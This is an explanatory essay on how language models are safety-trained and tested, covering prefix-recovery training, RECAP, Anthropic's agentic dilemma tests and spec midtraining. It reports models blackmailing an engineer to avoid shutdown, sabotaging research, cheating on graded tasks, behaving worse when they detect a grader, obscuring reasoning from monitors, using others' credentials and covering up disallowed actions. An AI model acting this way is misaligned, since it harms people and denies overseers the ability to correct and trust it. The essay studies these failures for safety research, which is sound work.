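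Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue for another explanation of the pattern in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*: later tokens get a weaker training signal, so the base model's preferences survive there. In one Llama model, penalizing the tokens that the base model favored reduced harmful completions from 47.5% to 0.2%. This suggests that the surviving preferences cause the harmful completions, but it doesn't show why they survived. A base model that sees the start of a refusal already predicts the rest fairly well, and well-predicted tokens produce small gradients. If the training data lacked bad openings, one would therefore expect weak signals at later tokens.

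### Examples that recover midway

To fix this, Qi and colleagues added the missing prefixes to the training data. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. Otherwise, the training text began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched to the refusal. The loss counted only the refusal, so the model learned to break off a harmful answer without being trained to write one.

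Scheduled sampling lacked reliable labels because a document doesn't show what should follow a prefix its author never wrote. In safety training, the correct label after a harmful opening is easy to supply, because the model should always stop.

After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed fewer than 5% of the answers that had begun badly. It now continued to diverge from the base model well into harmful answers. Its general quality dropped slightly, with its win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

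### Reasoning that starts from a flawed premise

Reasoning models write a long prefix before they answer, which gives a bad start more opportunity to affect the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from there. The average share of harmful requests that these four handled safely fell from 58% to 37%. When the other models instead continued from the safest model's reasoning, their average rose from 44% to 64%. In both cases, the models continued the pattern in their context, as they do in self-conditioning.

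Peng and colleagues then used flawed reasoning as a starting point for reinforcement learning, in a method called RECAP. They trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound risky, and mathematics problems. For about half of the harmful and risky-sounding requests, the model's reasoning began with about 500 words from another model. These words favored helping with the harmful requests and refusing the harmless ones. The model in training wrote the rest of the reasoning and the final answer. A grader scored the answer, and the update applied only to the tokens the model had written itself.

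This reverses the setup used by Lauffer and colleagues, in which the student began a session and the expert finished it. Here the student has to recover from a bad situation by itself, and the reward depends on whether it succeeds.

| Share of good answers | 8B, ordinary RL | 8B, RECAP | 14B, ordinary RL | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, after flawed reasoning | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
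| Disguised harmful requests, no borrowed reasoning | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The middle row is more surprising because the models wrote all of their own reasoning in that test. Practice at recovering from another model's bad start also helped them with difficult prompts. Models trained this way revised their reasoning partway through more often, which may explain the improvement.

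When every harmful request in training came with flawed reasoning for the model to continue, the model ended up less safe than when only half did, apparently because it had no practice at starting well. Supplying safe reasoning was worse than supplying none, because the model could earn its reward by continuing what it was given and never had to correct anything.

RECAP's reward covered only final answers. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affected the reasoning. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with RECAP and tested it after flawed starts. Its answers were safe 99.4% of the time, but only 57.8% of its reasoning traces contained a sentence that recognized the harm and turned away from it. When they also rewarded such recognition, with a larger reward the earlier it came, that share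 rose to 75.1%, while safe answers fell to 97.4%.

The mismatch matters more for an agent than for a chatbot whose user may never see the reasoning, because an agent can act on a bad line of thought before it gives a final answer. But rewarding the reasoning is risky. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that this can teach models to obscure their reasoning, which then no longer helps people who monitor it.

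### Safety data without tools

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas. Models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, training in other skills might have encouraged it, or safety training might not have covered such situations.

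Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety data, the vast majority of which were ordinary conversations without tool use. Such data had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models. In the tests, however, the model read through a company's emails and acted on its own. They think it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the tests when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

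The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behavior improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without their new data. But those runs used only tasks meant to reduce harm, so they can't show whether training in coding or other skills had contributed.

In another experiment, researchers changed the starting situations directly by adding tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to reinforcement learning tasks built around harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the task. Scores on the agent tests still improved somewhat faster than with the plain chat versions. Because the instructions also changed, the faster improvement can't be attributed to the tools alone.

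### Training on near-copies of the test

Training a model on the kinds of situations its safety training had missed reduced misconduct only modestly in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues used tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and sees an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, after a judge model had removed any in which the assistant took the unethical option. Average misconduct across the tests fell from 22% to 15%.

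They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and work openly within the rules. They deleted the instructions before training and again kept only the responses that showed good conduct. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often, while the old ones tended simply to pass over the opportunity.

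| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses regenerated with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Covering the test's states was not enough to eliminate the misconduct. In the first set of near-copies, the scenarios closely resembled the tests and the assistant behaved well in every transcript, so a model that reproduced those transcripts perfectly would never have misbehaved in those scenarios. Training on them still left two-thirds of the original misconduct. Most of that disappeared after training on different responses to the same kind of scenario.

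A transcript in which nobody commits blackmail is compatible with many policies. The policy could be to refuse blackmail on principle, to refrain only when blackmail is unlikely to work, or to act without recognizing the opportunity for blackmail. All three can produce the same good conduct in training but different conduct in the next scenario. A response that includes the reasons for an action rules out more of these policies, because the model has to predict the reasons as well as the action.

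Exposure bias doesn't seem to explain why the first set failed. Kutasov and colleagues describe its responses as on-policy, so the model was training on text much like its own. They also report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

Training on near-copies of the test scenarios, paired with better responses, reduced misconduct on the tests. It did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit that used other kinds of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on near-copies, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

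### Advice to people facing dilemmas

The advice data look quite different from the tests. A user describes a situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model, which has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own, advises them. Training on three million tokens of this data worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of them. The model trained on the advice data also did best of those compared in the broader audit.

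The success depended heavily on how the researchers produced the responses. Claude drafted each one, reread it alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and rewrote it to fit better. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, close to its starting level.

This complicates the comparison with the near-copies, whose responses came from extra instructions and filtering without the rewriting. Some of the 28-fold saving in data may therefore come from better responses, and some from the change of subject. The change of subject clearly wasn't enough on its own, since the advice conversations did worse than the first set of near-copies without the rewriting. The experiment does show that a model can learn to behave well as an agent from conversations in which it never acts as one.

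### Documents that explain the rules

Developers can also teach a model the reasons for a behavior before showing it examples of the behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a *model spec*, a text that describes how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on demonstrations.

Demonstrations can leave open how a model will behave in situations they do not cover. In one experiment, two copies of a small Llama model were first trained on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations that expressed these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American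 positions on politics.

The safety experiment used the same kind of agent dilemma as Anthropic's tests. The demonstrations were single exchanges without tools:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misconduct | Qwen3-32B: misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The test situations were new to the models, but the spec had discussed the subjects they tested, self-preservation and why a good end doesn't justify any means. With enough data, training Qwen3-32B on demonstrations that included reasoning also brought misconduct close to zero without the documents. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports two of the researchers' caveats, that they tested only one form of misconduct and did not try the method under reinforcement learning.

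In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to reduce harm.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behaved well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy scored highest and the second lowest. On chat tests, the first two scored about equally, and both did at least as well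 as the third. On agent tests, the three averages were indistinguishable.

The OpenAI documents also explained why the AI had avoided the other option, so including a reason doesn't guarantee that a text's effect will carry over. One difference between the studies is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents without demonstrations were much less effective than the two combined. Documents may therefore mostly shape what a model learns from later examples, though the studies also used different models and documents with different content.

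### Wider training or better reasons

Widening the training data has one clear advantage in that it works on gaps in prefixes. Peng and colleagues also tested a model trained on demonstrations of safe reasoning with a method called STAR. The eight-billion-parameter version handled 77% of harmful requests safely from a clean start, but only 59% after flawed reasoning, compared with almost 99% for RECAP. The STAR data are much simpler than Anthropic's, so richer explanations might better prepare a model to recover from flawed reasoning, but the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* don't test this.

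Widening safety training can also help with new starting situations if the added scenarios are varied enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment that mixed a small share of scenarios about honesty, fairness and similar traits into reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Training only on health scenarios improved results on tests for deception and for cheating at tasks, and training without health or science scenarios still improved results on health tests.

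This approach is limited because no list of situations is complete. Developers could add tools to safety training after Claude 4 because they had seen agents misbehave, but they can't add a situation nobody has thought of. Teaching a model reasons is attractive because the reasons might apply in such situations too. But this is hardest to check in those situations, and the successes so far involve dilemmas that researchers already knew how to write.

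In practice the two approaches overlap. The advice data supplied both reasons and new situations. Li and colleagues compared a spec that explained the values behind five rules with one of the same length that split the rules into many specific ones. Both led to less misconduct than the bare rules. Explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the gains from documents, better responses and more varied tasks were cumulative.

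These gains haven't solved the problem. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. We can't tell from these incidents alone whether gaps in safety training caused them. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, argues that developers increasingly need to look inside models to explain such behavior and to anticipate how training will shape alignment.

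### What a safety test measures

A safety test is also a sample of states, and its result applies to the states it sampled. Suppose a model behaves the same way whenever it meets the same situation, and that no situation is more than $C$ times as common in use as in the test. Then

$$\text{misconduct in use} \le C \times \text{misconduct in the test}.$$

This is the coverage bound for training loss, applied to testing. If 3,000 test runs show no misconduct, the true rate under test conditions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. With $C = 50$, the rate in use could be as high as 5%. If some situation arises in use but never in the test, $C$ is infinite and the test puts no limit on the rate in use, however many runs it includes.

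Many tests sample states close to the training data. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares them to testing a fork-recognition network on a new fork of a familiar design. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, would be a much harder test. According to the post, going from training a chatbot to relying on it for far larger responsibilities is like the harder test.

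Training on near-copies of a test makes the problem worse, because it lowers the test score more than it lowers misconduct elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes misconduct harder for developers to detect. The agent tests were therefore better evidence about the model trained on advice than about the one trained on near-copies.

The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. But clues that a situation is a test are part of the prefix, and the model can act on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the regular model on safety tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. When the researchers told it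 that it would be graded and made a grader visible, it also did harmful things that it otherwise refused to do. Testers who didn't include a grader would have missed this behavior.

By contrast, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they might be evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore overstated how often these models disregarded warnings. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so a test can rank models correctly even when the rate it gives for each one is wrong.

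OpenAI tries to bring test states closer to real ones by removing identifying details from real conversations and having a new model continue them from the same point. For agents, another model has to simulate the tools' replies, and inconsistencies in those replies can reveal that the setting is artificial. The conversations also come from sessions with earlier models, so they may lack the prefixes that the new model would produce over a long session of its own.

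OpenAI also uses other AI agents to search for failures. The agents change the task after each attempt based on how the model responded. These searches have found cases that fixed tests did not include, such as models using other people's credentials to finish a task. They can reach states that no one had written down in advance, but because they look for failures on purpose, their results don't show how often those failures occur in ordinary use.
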